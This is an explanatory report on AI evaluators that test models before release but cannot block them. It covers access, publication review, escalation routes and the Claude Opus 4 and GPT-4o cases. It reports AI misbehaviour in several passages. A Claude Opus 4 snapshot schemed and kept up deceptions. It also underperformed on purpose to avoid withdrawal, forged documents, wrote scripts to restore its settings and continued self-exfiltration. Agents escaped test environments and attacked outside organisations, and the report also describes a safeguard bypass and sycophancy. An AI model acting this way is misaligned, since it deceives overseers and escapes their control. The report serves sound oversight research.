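# What Happens After an AI Evaluator Reports Concerns but Cannot Block Release

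## What is an evaluator that cannot block a release?

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often let outsiders test a model before its public release. The testers look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and report what they find. The company's leaders then decide whether to release the model, and a tester who disagrees usually has no legal means of stopping them. An advisory-only evaluator is a person or body that tests a model and reports on it but has no authority to stop its release. The developer is the company that builds the model and makes that decision.

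### Evaluation and release

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defines evaluations as thorough assessments of a system's "safety-relevant properties". Some of these are abilities, such as helping an unskilled attacker cause real harm, deceiving human operators or copying itself. Others concern the system's safeguards, including how easily a user can get past them. OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations foundations* similarly sorts the claims that evaluators test into claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how it compares with other models under equal conditions.

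*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would try to sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. It also examined whether the models could tell the simulation from real use, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it.

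Such results are evidence but seldom proof. The UK government warned in 2023 that evaluations might not reveal the full limits of a model's capabilities, and said its institute would not certify any system as "safe". Evaluators also often have little time. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026. A near-final version is a snapshot saved during development, and it may differ from the one customers get. An evaluator can therefore miss something serious, and a developer can dispute a concern in good faith.

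A decision to release a model is also a set of decisions about who gets it, when, and with which protections, and an evaluator's concern may count against one of these but not the others. For example, on 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two products built on the same underlying model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

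A developer's leadership makes these choices under a safety framework, which is the developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses set thresholds. The evaluation group METR prototyped an early version of the idea, in which a developer plans its safeguards around measured capabilities, and many developers have since adopted policies that build on it. A safety framework can bind the developer's staff, but it gives an outside evaluator no vote, and the developer both writes and interprets it.

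### Who the evaluators are

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. In June 2026 it published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Donors fund METR, which takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free model access that they provide. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything, or to be providing "meaningful oversight or accountability".

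Apollo Research does similar work but is funded differently. It began under a nonprofit sponsor, but Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and that it had raised money from investors to build safety products. The change matters for judging its independence because Apollo now hopes to sell tools to the kind of company whose models it tests. To protect that independence, it has reserved board seats for directors who may put the mission first. Neither METR nor Apollo has any public authority. Each gets access by agreement with the developer, and the terms determine what it can see and say.

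Governments also run evaluators that cannot block a release. The UK AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In September 2026 it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute has no regulatory power, and its founding paper calls it "not a regulator" and disclaims responsibility for release decisions. It sees models early under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, which Sandle described for Reuters in August 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Sandle that these agreements cover almost every frontier model (the most capable of their time)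 from Western companies, and that Britain would consider regulation if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, thinks the system already leaves an enforcement gap. It wants a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

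The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. When it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what the model itself can do. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists "voluntary product improvements" among the things the agreements support, which fits an advisory role.

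It is harder to say whether the American system as a whole is still advisory. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this review as voluntary, and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes a clause under which the section authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But ten days after the order, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

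In July two unnamed sources told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models, a decision developers had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The administration completed its testing framework in August, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in mid-October that it was still unpublished. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". That may well be right about the pressure on companies, but outsiders cannot be sure without seeing the text. None of this gives CAISI's testers a veto, though officials with other legal powers can act with or without the testers' findings.

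The remaining evaluators work for the developer. When Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic's own staff ran the comparison tests that the company relied on to judge how serious the problem was. Such employees can usually see more of a model, and see it earlier, than outside evaluators can. But they answer to the managers who want to release it, and their employer controls what the public learns of their work. In 2023 the UK government observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and that nobody outside could verify the results. A recent experiment, the embedded assessment, gives outsiders employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and aims to preserve their freedom to publish. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* describes a pilot in which six people from Apollo work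 within OpenAI for four months and prepare two public reports.

A company may not sell a new drug until a medicines regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, approves it. None of these AI evaluators has that power over a release, so they must rely on persuasion.

### From a finding to a verified change

A finding is what an evaluator observed or concluded about a model or safeguard, such as the UK institute's result on GPT-6 Astra and supply-chain attacks. A recommendation is what the evaluator asks the developer to do about a finding. In that case, the evaluator might ask the developer to require a person's approval before the model publishes any software. Evaluators often report findings without recommendations, which leaves the developer to work out what an adequate reply would be.

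A documented response is the developer's written statement of what it did, or declined to do, about a finding or recommendation. A verified change is one that someone other than the developer has checked. Readers can easily mistake a documented response for a verified change, because a well-written response makes the matter seem closed.

The Fable 5 episode contains most of these pieces, although it took place after release. Amazon found that certain prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In a response published on 30 June, Anthropic partly disagreed. Its tests showed that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, so it classed the bypass as minor. It still addressed the problem by training a new classifier, a smaller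 AI system that watches requests and blocks suspect ones. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests.

Outside verification of the change was thin, though much better than none. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". But the public learned of that verdict through Anthropic, the developer. The verdict also concerns the safeguards in general, so it does not confirm the 99% figure for the particular technique that Amazon reported.

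### What can follow a concern

If an evaluator reports before release that a certain attack gets past a model's safeguards, the developer may fix the fault and then release the model. Everyone involved would prefer this outcome. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how the institute and CAISI have both worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and repair vulnerabilities.

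If no quick fix exists, the developer may delay the release. Outsiders will often struggle to recognise a delay, because the company may never have announced a release date. The developer can also delay only the wider release, giving the model to a few trusted partners while work continues.

The developer may instead release the model with the fault unfixed and publish its reason, perhaps in the system card, a report released with the model that describes its tests and safeguards. The reason may be good. For example, the attack might need rare expertise, or cheaper tools might already do the same damage. Publishing the reason lets others, including the evaluator who raised the concern, judge it.

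The last possibility is that the developer releases the system without commenting on the evaluator's concern. The developer may have fixed the fault without mentioning it, or considered the concern and rejected it for sound reasons, or the report may never have reached anyone with the authority to act. The public cannot tell which of these happened, so silence is only weak evidence of neglect.

### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

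Because silence can hide both good and bad conduct, it helps to ask what an arrangement requires and what it reveals, whatever the developer's intentions. Four questions cover most of this.

1. **Is the concern published?** If it is not, nobody outside knows that there is anything to answer. Publication can depend on a contract, since some developers hold a right of publication review, which lets them read and sometimes approve or redact a report before it appears. It can also depend on politics. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the June order, and Senator Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, wrote to two White House officials about such reports. Some secrecy is defensible, because a full account of a working attack would help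 attackers. A short statement that a concern exists, and how serious the evaluator thinks it is, carries much less of that risk.

2. **Must the developer answer it?** A company that replies out of goodwill can stop replying when the concern is awkward or the schedule tight, and those are the occasions on which an answer is worth most. A duty to answer might come from a contract, a statute or a supervisor such as the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees providers of general-purpose AI models. It need not oblige the developer to agree. "We considered this and will not act, because..." would satisfy it.

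3. **Is the answer published?** A private reply may satisfy the evaluator, who can then press the point or drop it. Customers, legislators and rival researchers learn nothing from it. A public answer also puts the developer on record with something testable. Once Anthropic had written that its classifier blocked a technique in over 99% of cases, anyone with suitable access had a number to check.

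4. **Does anyone else check the change?** Developers can be wrong about their own repairs without any dishonesty. A filter that stops one form of an attack may miss a close variant, and a fix that works on a snapshot may not survive into the version on sale. The most direct check is a retest, in which an evaluator runs the same test again after the developer says it has fixed the problem. That takes renewed access to the model, which under a voluntary arrangement is again the developer's to give.

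## How does a concern travel from the evaluator to the release decision?

The evaluator and the developer must first agree on what to test, and the developer must provide access. The evaluator then shares its findings privately with the developer, which may or may not reply, and the developer's leaders decide about the release. If the evaluator wants to publish, the developer usually reads the draft first. Publication may come before or after the release. The developer controls most of these steps, and a concern can stop at any of them.

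### Agreeing the scope

The developer first decides whether to invite an outside evaluator, a choice that safety frameworks leave open. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use outside evaluators "as appropriate", and OpenAI does so "when available and feasible", according to the wording collected in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading developers, likewise treats outside assessments as a supplement to the work of a company's own teams.

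The developer also picks the evaluator, as the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out. This choice can skew the public record even if nobody tampers with a finding. Charnock and colleagues note that a company may be more willing to commission a one-off review when it expects a good result.

A planned public release usually triggers outside testing, so a model that a developer builds only for its own staff may never get any. That gap mattered in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on several models, including one that existed only inside OpenAI.

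OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate an incident. The terms of the inquiry are unusually well documented, though it was not a pre-release test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI set the period under study, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators had seven specific questions to answer. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave the dates as 7 to 13 July, the period from which nearly all the material came.

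The scope left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's internal investigation and planned fixes. Excluding the fixes settled the last of the four questions in advance, because the outsiders would not be checking them regardless of what the review found.

Evaluators also narrow the scope of their own assessments. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, it examined whether similar models might soon automate AI research or survive on their own outside human control. It did not assess misuse or alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend. It also left out most kinds of sabotage inside OpenAI, partly because a convincing study might need much closer collaboration with the company. METR's verdict of "low risk" therefore covers only the dangers it examined.

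### Getting access

Evaluators usually test a snapshot of the model through an API, which lets them send prompts and receive outputs while the model stays on the developer's computers. What they can learn depends on which snapshot they get. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm, requests one snapshot as close as possible to the release version and another without safety filters. If its access was too limited to judge a risk, it says so in its public report.

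An evaluator has to take the developer's word for anything it cannot test. METR based its conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on a list of assurances from OpenAI, including one that no training had directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR published the list and wrote that it had assumed the statements were true without verifying them. If one of them was wrong, METR would have missed a concern, and nobody outside OpenAI would have noticed.

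An evaluator has some leverage because it can write down what is missing. OpenAI originally planned to host the METR and Redwood team on site for two days at the end of July. In its first report, the team raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and OpenAI invited it back for two more days. In its second report, the team noted that the data were incomplete. It then made a third visit, with a fuller set of transcripts, bringing the total to six days.

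METR credits OpenAI's willingness to share, and that may be the whole explanation. But a developer also has a reason to fill gaps in its cooperation if it expects a public report to list them. The investigators still could not run the main model involved in the attack or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

### The private report and the developer's reply

The evaluator normally shows the developer its full findings before anyone else sees them. This allows the report to include material too sensitive to publish and lets the developer begin repairs at once. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version. During METR's pilot inside Anthropic in March 2026, Anthropic fixed one bug less than 24 hours after METR found it.

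If the private report goes only to the team whose work it criticises, that team may handle it informally, and the people who decide about the release may never hear of it. Charnock and colleagues want a named senior employee to receive the findings and be formally accountable for the developer's response.

The paper also proposes that the developer respond with a public report stating which recommendations it intends to adopt, how and by when, and why it declines the others. The developer would then publish regular progress updates. Meanwhile, the evaluator would report at least every quarter and list the recommendations that the developer had not yet addressed.

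The evaluator's list may be the more useful half. A developer can reply vaguely or not at all, but it can't easily hide that the same item has been on the evaluator's list for three quarters in a row. The paper also recommends continuous access, which would let evaluators test whether a fix works and whether it keeps working as the developer's systems change. If developers accepted all the recommendations, all four questions would get fairly good answers.

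No developer has yet agreed to everything the paper proposes, and the paper is mainly about the risks of AI that developers use internally. The proposed procedures would suit a public release just as well, but a release leaves less time, and a quarterly report could easily arrive after the launch.

### Where an unresolved concern can go

An evaluator that thinks the reply is inadequate may want to take the matter to someone with more authority. Charnock and colleagues describe four possible arrangements for doing so.

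| Escalation route | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No formal procedure: the evaluator reports to the developer, and existing processes take over | Least to set up, so developers agree to it most readily | Senior people may never see the finding, and the evaluator has nowhere to take a poor reply |
| A designated senior employee responsible for safety | One accountable person outside the criticised team sees the finding | That person may have reasons to play it down, or too little influence to force an expensive fix |
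| An independent oversight body, such as the board | People with authority over management get a second look | The body needs real independence and power, and it is hard to define which concerns should reach it |
| A government body | Officials may be able to investigate and order a fix when the company's own oversight fails | The developer faces legal and reputational risk, and may refuse to host evaluators at all |

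METR's pilot at Anthropic appears to have had no formal procedure for escalating concerns. Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings, but METR's public report describes no route METR could have used if Anthropic had refused to act. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could fill the senior employee's role, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust could act as the oversight body. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee.

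The paper recommends that developers adopt both of these internal routes now. As embedded assessments mature, it recommends adding the government route for particularly serious cases, such as possible legal violations or imminent safety threats. In those cases, the evaluator would send officials a largely unredacted report. Until that route is added, individual evaluators would keep any legal right they have to blow the whistle.

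This order is sensible, but it follows what developers are likely to accept. Each further step gives the evaluator's concern more weight and the developer a stronger reason to refuse to work with the evaluator. As long as participation is voluntary, the developer decides how many of these steps to accept.

Two practical problems affect every route. An evaluator who has finished a short assessment may not learn that the developer ignored a concern until the next assessment, if there is one. Escalation also changes who hears the concern without delaying the release, so the developer can launch before the board has considered it unless the agreement provides for a delay.

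### The release decision

Outsiders rarely see how a developer's leaders weigh an evaluator's concern. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions. Embedding could at least let evaluators see how leaders weigh their concerns. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators read the records of deployment decisions and attend important meetings, which would show whether anyone raised the concern and how others responded.

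The findings often don't translate neatly into a yes or no on release. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes. It then extended the trend under aggressive assumptions and projected a worst case of around 13 hours by April 2026. METR judged that even a model that could handle 20-hour tasks would not be capable enough to pose the dangers it was considering.

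This is useful evidence about where OpenAI's models were heading, but it contains no advice on whether to release this one. If the projection had been 30 hours, OpenAI's leaders would have had to work out what that meant for the release, and they could have reasonably concluded that the problem lay with future models. A concern can reach the meeting where release is decided and still have no effect because nobody has said what it implies for that decision. Evaluators could reduce this risk by adding a recommendation to their findings.

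### Publication review and redaction

Developers have legitimate reasons to read an evaluator's draft before publication. The evaluator may have misunderstood the system, or the draft may contain a trade secret or a working attack. What the developer can do after reading the draft is important, and it has varied widely.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the most restrictive terms of the well-documented cases. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and it noted at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval" of the post. Lawyers might reasonably check for confidential information, but a communications department looks after the company's reputation, so requiring its approval also gives the developer a say over embarrassing material.

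METR's verdict was favourable and OpenAI had little reason to object, so the case doesn't show what would have happened to a critical report. The note was still valuable because readers could use it to decide how much independence to assume.

METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026 on much freer terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information, but METR could publish without their approval and had editorial control over the report's conclusions and wording. Even so, Charnock and colleagues point out that the report omits some supporting context without marking each omission. Readers therefore can't always tell where the evidence for its conclusions has gaps.

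In the OpenAI investigation, the company agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. When it did, the two sides looked for wording that would tell readers roughly what was missing.

They also needed a safeguard in case they could not agree on the wording, so the first page of the report includes a statement that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions other than those noted in the text. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let the text mention it, METR could have changed this statement. Readers would then have known that something was missing, but not what it was.

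METR reports that, in addition to the redactions, it made corrections and edits to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after OpenAI gave feedback before publication. OpenAI then published its own report on the incident, which drew partly on the outside investigation. METR, by contrast, had no chance to see or comment on that report before publication, and confirming its claims was out of scope.

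Narrower terms are possible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed letting a developer redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. SecureBio already does something similar, letting developers see its reports in advance and identify confidential business information, but giving them no authority to conceal a poor result. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio also publishes its own report alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

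A developer might want the stronger protection of an exit clause, which would let it block publication of the findings altogether. In the version Charnock and colleagues discuss, the public would still learn the assessment's purpose and dates. They accept that such a clause could persuade reluctant developers to take part, but they recommend against giving developers any power to block findings.

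They are right to be wary of it, because a bare announcement that an independent review took place can lead readers to think the model passed. The clause would also matter most when the findings were worst, so the published record would look better than the true one.

How much detail to publish is a separate problem. A summary is quicker to clear for publication, but readers have to trust conclusions they cannot check, and choosing what to leave out can lead to arguments. A near miss, for instance, might be dropped because no harm resulted. A detailed report gives outsiders the evidence, but it takes longer to review and is more likely to expose something dangerous. The Canadian government advises evaluators to be as transparent as possible by default (ISED, *What information should AI evaluators share?*). That seems the right starting point, because an evaluator who leaves out only specific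 details can explain each omission, so readers don't have to guess what is missing.

### What the AI Evaluator Forum's standard asks for

If every evaluator negotiates alone, a developer can favour whichever one accepts the weakest terms, and a shared standard makes this harder. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside evaluators founded and chaired by Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for AI oversight. Transluce's *Governance* page lists AEF-1, the Forum's standard and checklist for independent evaluations, with the date 4 December 2025.

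*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions for independent evaluation. An evaluator needs enough technical access to put open-ended queries to the model and, ideally, to see its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the evaluation's scope, its methods and how the results are presented.

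SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says that under these rules it sometimes charges companies for the cost of an assessment but never accepts money that depends on the outcome. It also says that it discloses any funding in its public reports and, when it redacts something, indicates whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

Shortly before the standard appeared, OpenAI required approval for the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max post, which would be hard to reconcile with an evaluator's control over how it presents results. In August 2026, OpenAI could redact any non-public information, which also went well beyond what SecureBio accepts. The standard has no legal force, so an evaluator offered poor terms must still choose between accepting them and learning nothing.

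In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter about embedded assessments, after the heads of several AI companies endorsed the idea. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators that keep full editorial control and have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. A firm like Apollo might not meet the second condition if it sold its safety products to a developer it was also evaluating.

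The letter also asks companies to embed several organisations and to let them share their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff. This would especially help keep concerns from being suppressed, since a developer would find it harder to talk several evaluators out of the same finding.

These conditions protect the evaluation and the report, but a developer could respect all of them and still do nothing about what the evaluator found.

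Critics doubt that they protect even the evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the Forum's members are closely tied to the AI industry through their funders and through people who move between the two. Bak-Coleman's sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), argues that the employment check in the standard's conflict-of-interest rules misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.

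Those gaps look fixable, and some overlap is hard to avoid in a field where few people have the necessary skills. It is harder to answer another of Bak-Coleman's objections, that the standard cannot stop a developer from using its control over future access to influence a current evaluation.

### Dependence on the next invitation

An evaluator that wants to test a developer's next model needs that developer's permission. This can affect what the evaluator writes even if nobody makes a threat. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier research which found that people who depend on industry infrastructure feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that might make them lose access.

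Their own study looked at twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa between 2022 and 2025. Evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power, funding or access to models were at most partially independent. The sample is small and the projects were very different from a pre-release test at OpenAI, but the evaluators depended on others in much the same way.

The best direct evidence comes from METR. In a footnote to its report on the OpenAI incident, METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies. It had been "consciously aware" that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. It said these considerations had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive claims and conclusions.

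METR deserves credit for publishing this, and there is no particular reason to doubt its conclusions. But readers cannot see what METR would have written without the worry that a harsh report might end outside investigations. That worry was partly for the public, because ending those investigations might leave everyone less informed. This makes the pressure harder to resist, since softening a report can feel responsible.

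Developers sometimes leave evaluators out of pre-release testing. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that the company declined to submit the model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing before release, although it gave access to similar American organisations. The institute had never before missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic had not responded to ITPro's request for an explanation when the article was published.

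This was not necessarily punishment for the institute's recent post about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, an earlier model. Anthropic had already admitted that its agents had escaped test environments and breached other organisations, so the post was not uniquely embarrassing. The American export controls of June might also have made the company cautious about foreign testers. British officials reportedly saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

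None of these explanations is established. The British government responded that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

Whatever Anthropic's motive, the episode shows how little protection an evaluator has. Even a well-funded government institute had no right to see the model, so a small nonprofit watching this could conclude that its own access is no more secure.

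Charnock and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the incentive to soften findings. Evaluators could wait for a set period before taking a job with a developer they have assessed, rotate between assessments, and disclose their conflicts of interest. These measures deal mainly with personal ties. Rotation also has a drawback, because each new person must learn the developer's systems from the beginning.

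Continuous access would do more to protect evaluators from not being invited back, because the developer would have to openly end an existing arrangement instead of quietly not starting a new one. Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting an outside team with "ongoing access", but he called the commitment unilateral, so Anthropic could also end it on its own.

A firmer solution would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the EU's AI Office has held a workshop on who should count as qualified and independent. An evaluator with its own funding and accreditation could withstand losing one developer's goodwill, provided that someone other than the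 developer could restore its access.

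## What have developers done after a warning?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and disclosed in the system card that Apollo Research had advised against deploying an early snapshot of the model. Few other outside warnings are as well documented, because Anthropic published Apollo's findings alongside its own reply, and Apollo later wrote about the episode.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

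Anthropic had hired Apollo to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own testing. In Apollo's tests, a model works inside a simulated company and has a goal it could reach by deceiving the people it works for, behaviour that Apollo calls scheming. In its summary for Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), Apollo rated the snapshot more prone to strategic deception than any frontier model it had previously studied. The snapshot sometimes kept up a deception when testers asked follow-up questions. It could also underperform on purpose after learning that a high score would lead to its withdrawal.

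Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* describes the most extreme run. The snapshot forged a fictional farming company's ten-year commitment to animal welfare, with fake signatures from a regulator and shareholders, and drafted a press release announcing it. It also wrote scripts to keep restoring its preferred settings, but it got the configuration wrong, so the plan would probably have failed.

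Apollo advised against "deploying this model either internally or externally" because the snapshot deceived so often. Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe, though, and found it worse at sabotaging other AI models than two earlier Claude models were.

Anthropic agreed with much of this. Its own staff had seen similar behaviour, and it called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7, its previous leading model, highly concerning. It attributed most of the problem to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets up each conversation, which outside companies can write for their own products. While investigating, staff discovered they had accidentally omitted the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts from training. They restored it, but did not think the omission was the whole cause, so they also made several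 other changes to the training.

Anthropic gave some evidence that this had worked. In one of its own tests, it used a system prompt to instruct the model to help sell sham medical products through an advice app. Early snapshots complied almost every time, but the released model complied at the much lower rate of earlier Claude models.

Anthropic also criticised Apollo's scenarios. Most of them told the model to pursue its goal "at any cost", and toy company names such as "SocialMedia Co." made them look artificial. These are fair reasons to doubt that the results show how the snapshot would have behaved in real use. They explain less well why it did so much worse than earlier models, since Apollo largely used the same methods as in its previous work.

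Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It had run similar scenarios with its own automated auditing tool, and based on those it believed the model's behaviour was now "roughly in line with other deployed models".

Anthropic also admitted that it had not fixed a related fault. Once Opus 4 believed that it had begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would generally carry on. Anthropic added training against this only very late, and the behaviour largely remained in the released model. The company said it went ahead anyway because its security could stop a model of this ability from escaping, and because the model generally avoided starting such an attempt.

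### Did anyone check the fix?

In the LessWrong post *Notes on Claude 4 system card*, a writer who had taken part in IT audits was surprised that Apollo had not tested the final version. IT auditors re-examine a repaired part to confirm that the repair worked and did not introduce new faults. The writer also worried that one glaring problem had used up Apollo's time and hidden subtler ones. Anthropic's safety framework required the company only to seek outside feedback, so it could release the model without Apollo's agreement.

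A commenter replied that this model was very unlikely to do catastrophic damage. The commenter thought it made more sense for Anthropic to do its best with the fix and publish as much as it could, so that everyone would understand the problem better by the time it became dangerous. The writer accepted that the risk was low. A reader of another critical post, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, also found it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again for the final evaluations, but thought other companies behaved far worse because they neither admitted such risks nor took reasonable precautions.

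The commenter was probably right that Opus 4 posed little danger. A retest would still have been worthwhile, because a developer that skips retests for low-risk models will have no practice at them when it has a dangerous one.

Anthropic may have had little time to respond. The forged commitment in Apollo's transcript is dated 29 April 2025, and Apollo gave its scenarios believable dates, so the tests probably took place about three weeks before the release. Anthropic also could not simply have run the tests itself, because Apollo had not shared the full details of its evaluations, as Anthropic (2025) disclosed in its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which METR reviewed. An evaluator has a good reason to withhold those details, since a developer that knew the tests could train a model to pass them, but withholding them means that only the evaluator can repeat the tests.

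Apollo tested the released model after the launch and, with Anthropic's permission, published a comparison with the snapshot. It used seven tasks, each with two levels of prompting. The strong prompt told the model that nothing except its goal mattered. The weak prompt only stated the goal, and in one task Apollo gave no goal at all. Under weak prompting, the released model schemed about half as often as the snapshot, a statistically significant drop, but still more often than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. Under strong prompting, Apollo found no significant change.

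An outsider confirmed part of the improvement. Anthropic's belief that Opus 4 was in line with other deployed models may have been true if it meant models across the industry, but it does not fit a comparison with the company's own Sonnet models.

The pattern is also a little puzzling. Anthropic had mostly blamed the snapshot's deference to harmful system prompts, so one might have expected the largest improvement under the most forceful prompts, but Apollo found none there. Perhaps this is because Apollo's prompts set harmless goals, such as promoting renewable energy. Training a model to refuse harmful instructions doesn't necessarily make it more scrupulous about how it carries out harmless ones.

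Apollo was later unsure whether its advice had been right or overly cautious. It had not known how Anthropic trained the snapshot or which safeguards the released model would have, and it found it hard to infer real-world behaviour from such simple scenarios. It described the advice as a soft recommendation not to deploy the snapshot before further investigation and safety training. It also restated the advice more precisely, saying that everyday users were likely to experience some deception and that Anthropic should find out where the scheming came from, especially under weak prompting, before deploying the model.

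By that standard, Anthropic did most of what Apollo wanted. It looked for the cause, trained the model further and released a different version, so it is misleading to say that Anthropic released the model Apollo had warned against.

Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's staff stopped using the snapshot after the advice against internal deployment. Anthropic's published reply concerned the version it was about to release. Outsiders also cannot tell how much weight Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer gave the advice. Those two together decided which level of safeguards the release needed.

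### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

A month before the Opus 4 release, OpenAI overrode a much vaguer warning from its own staff about an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. Expert testers had talked to the new version, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about a change in tone and style than about sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users even when that does them no good.

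OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated evaluations were generally good. So were the A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of everyone else. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company decided to rely on the evaluations and A/B tests despite the testers' unease.

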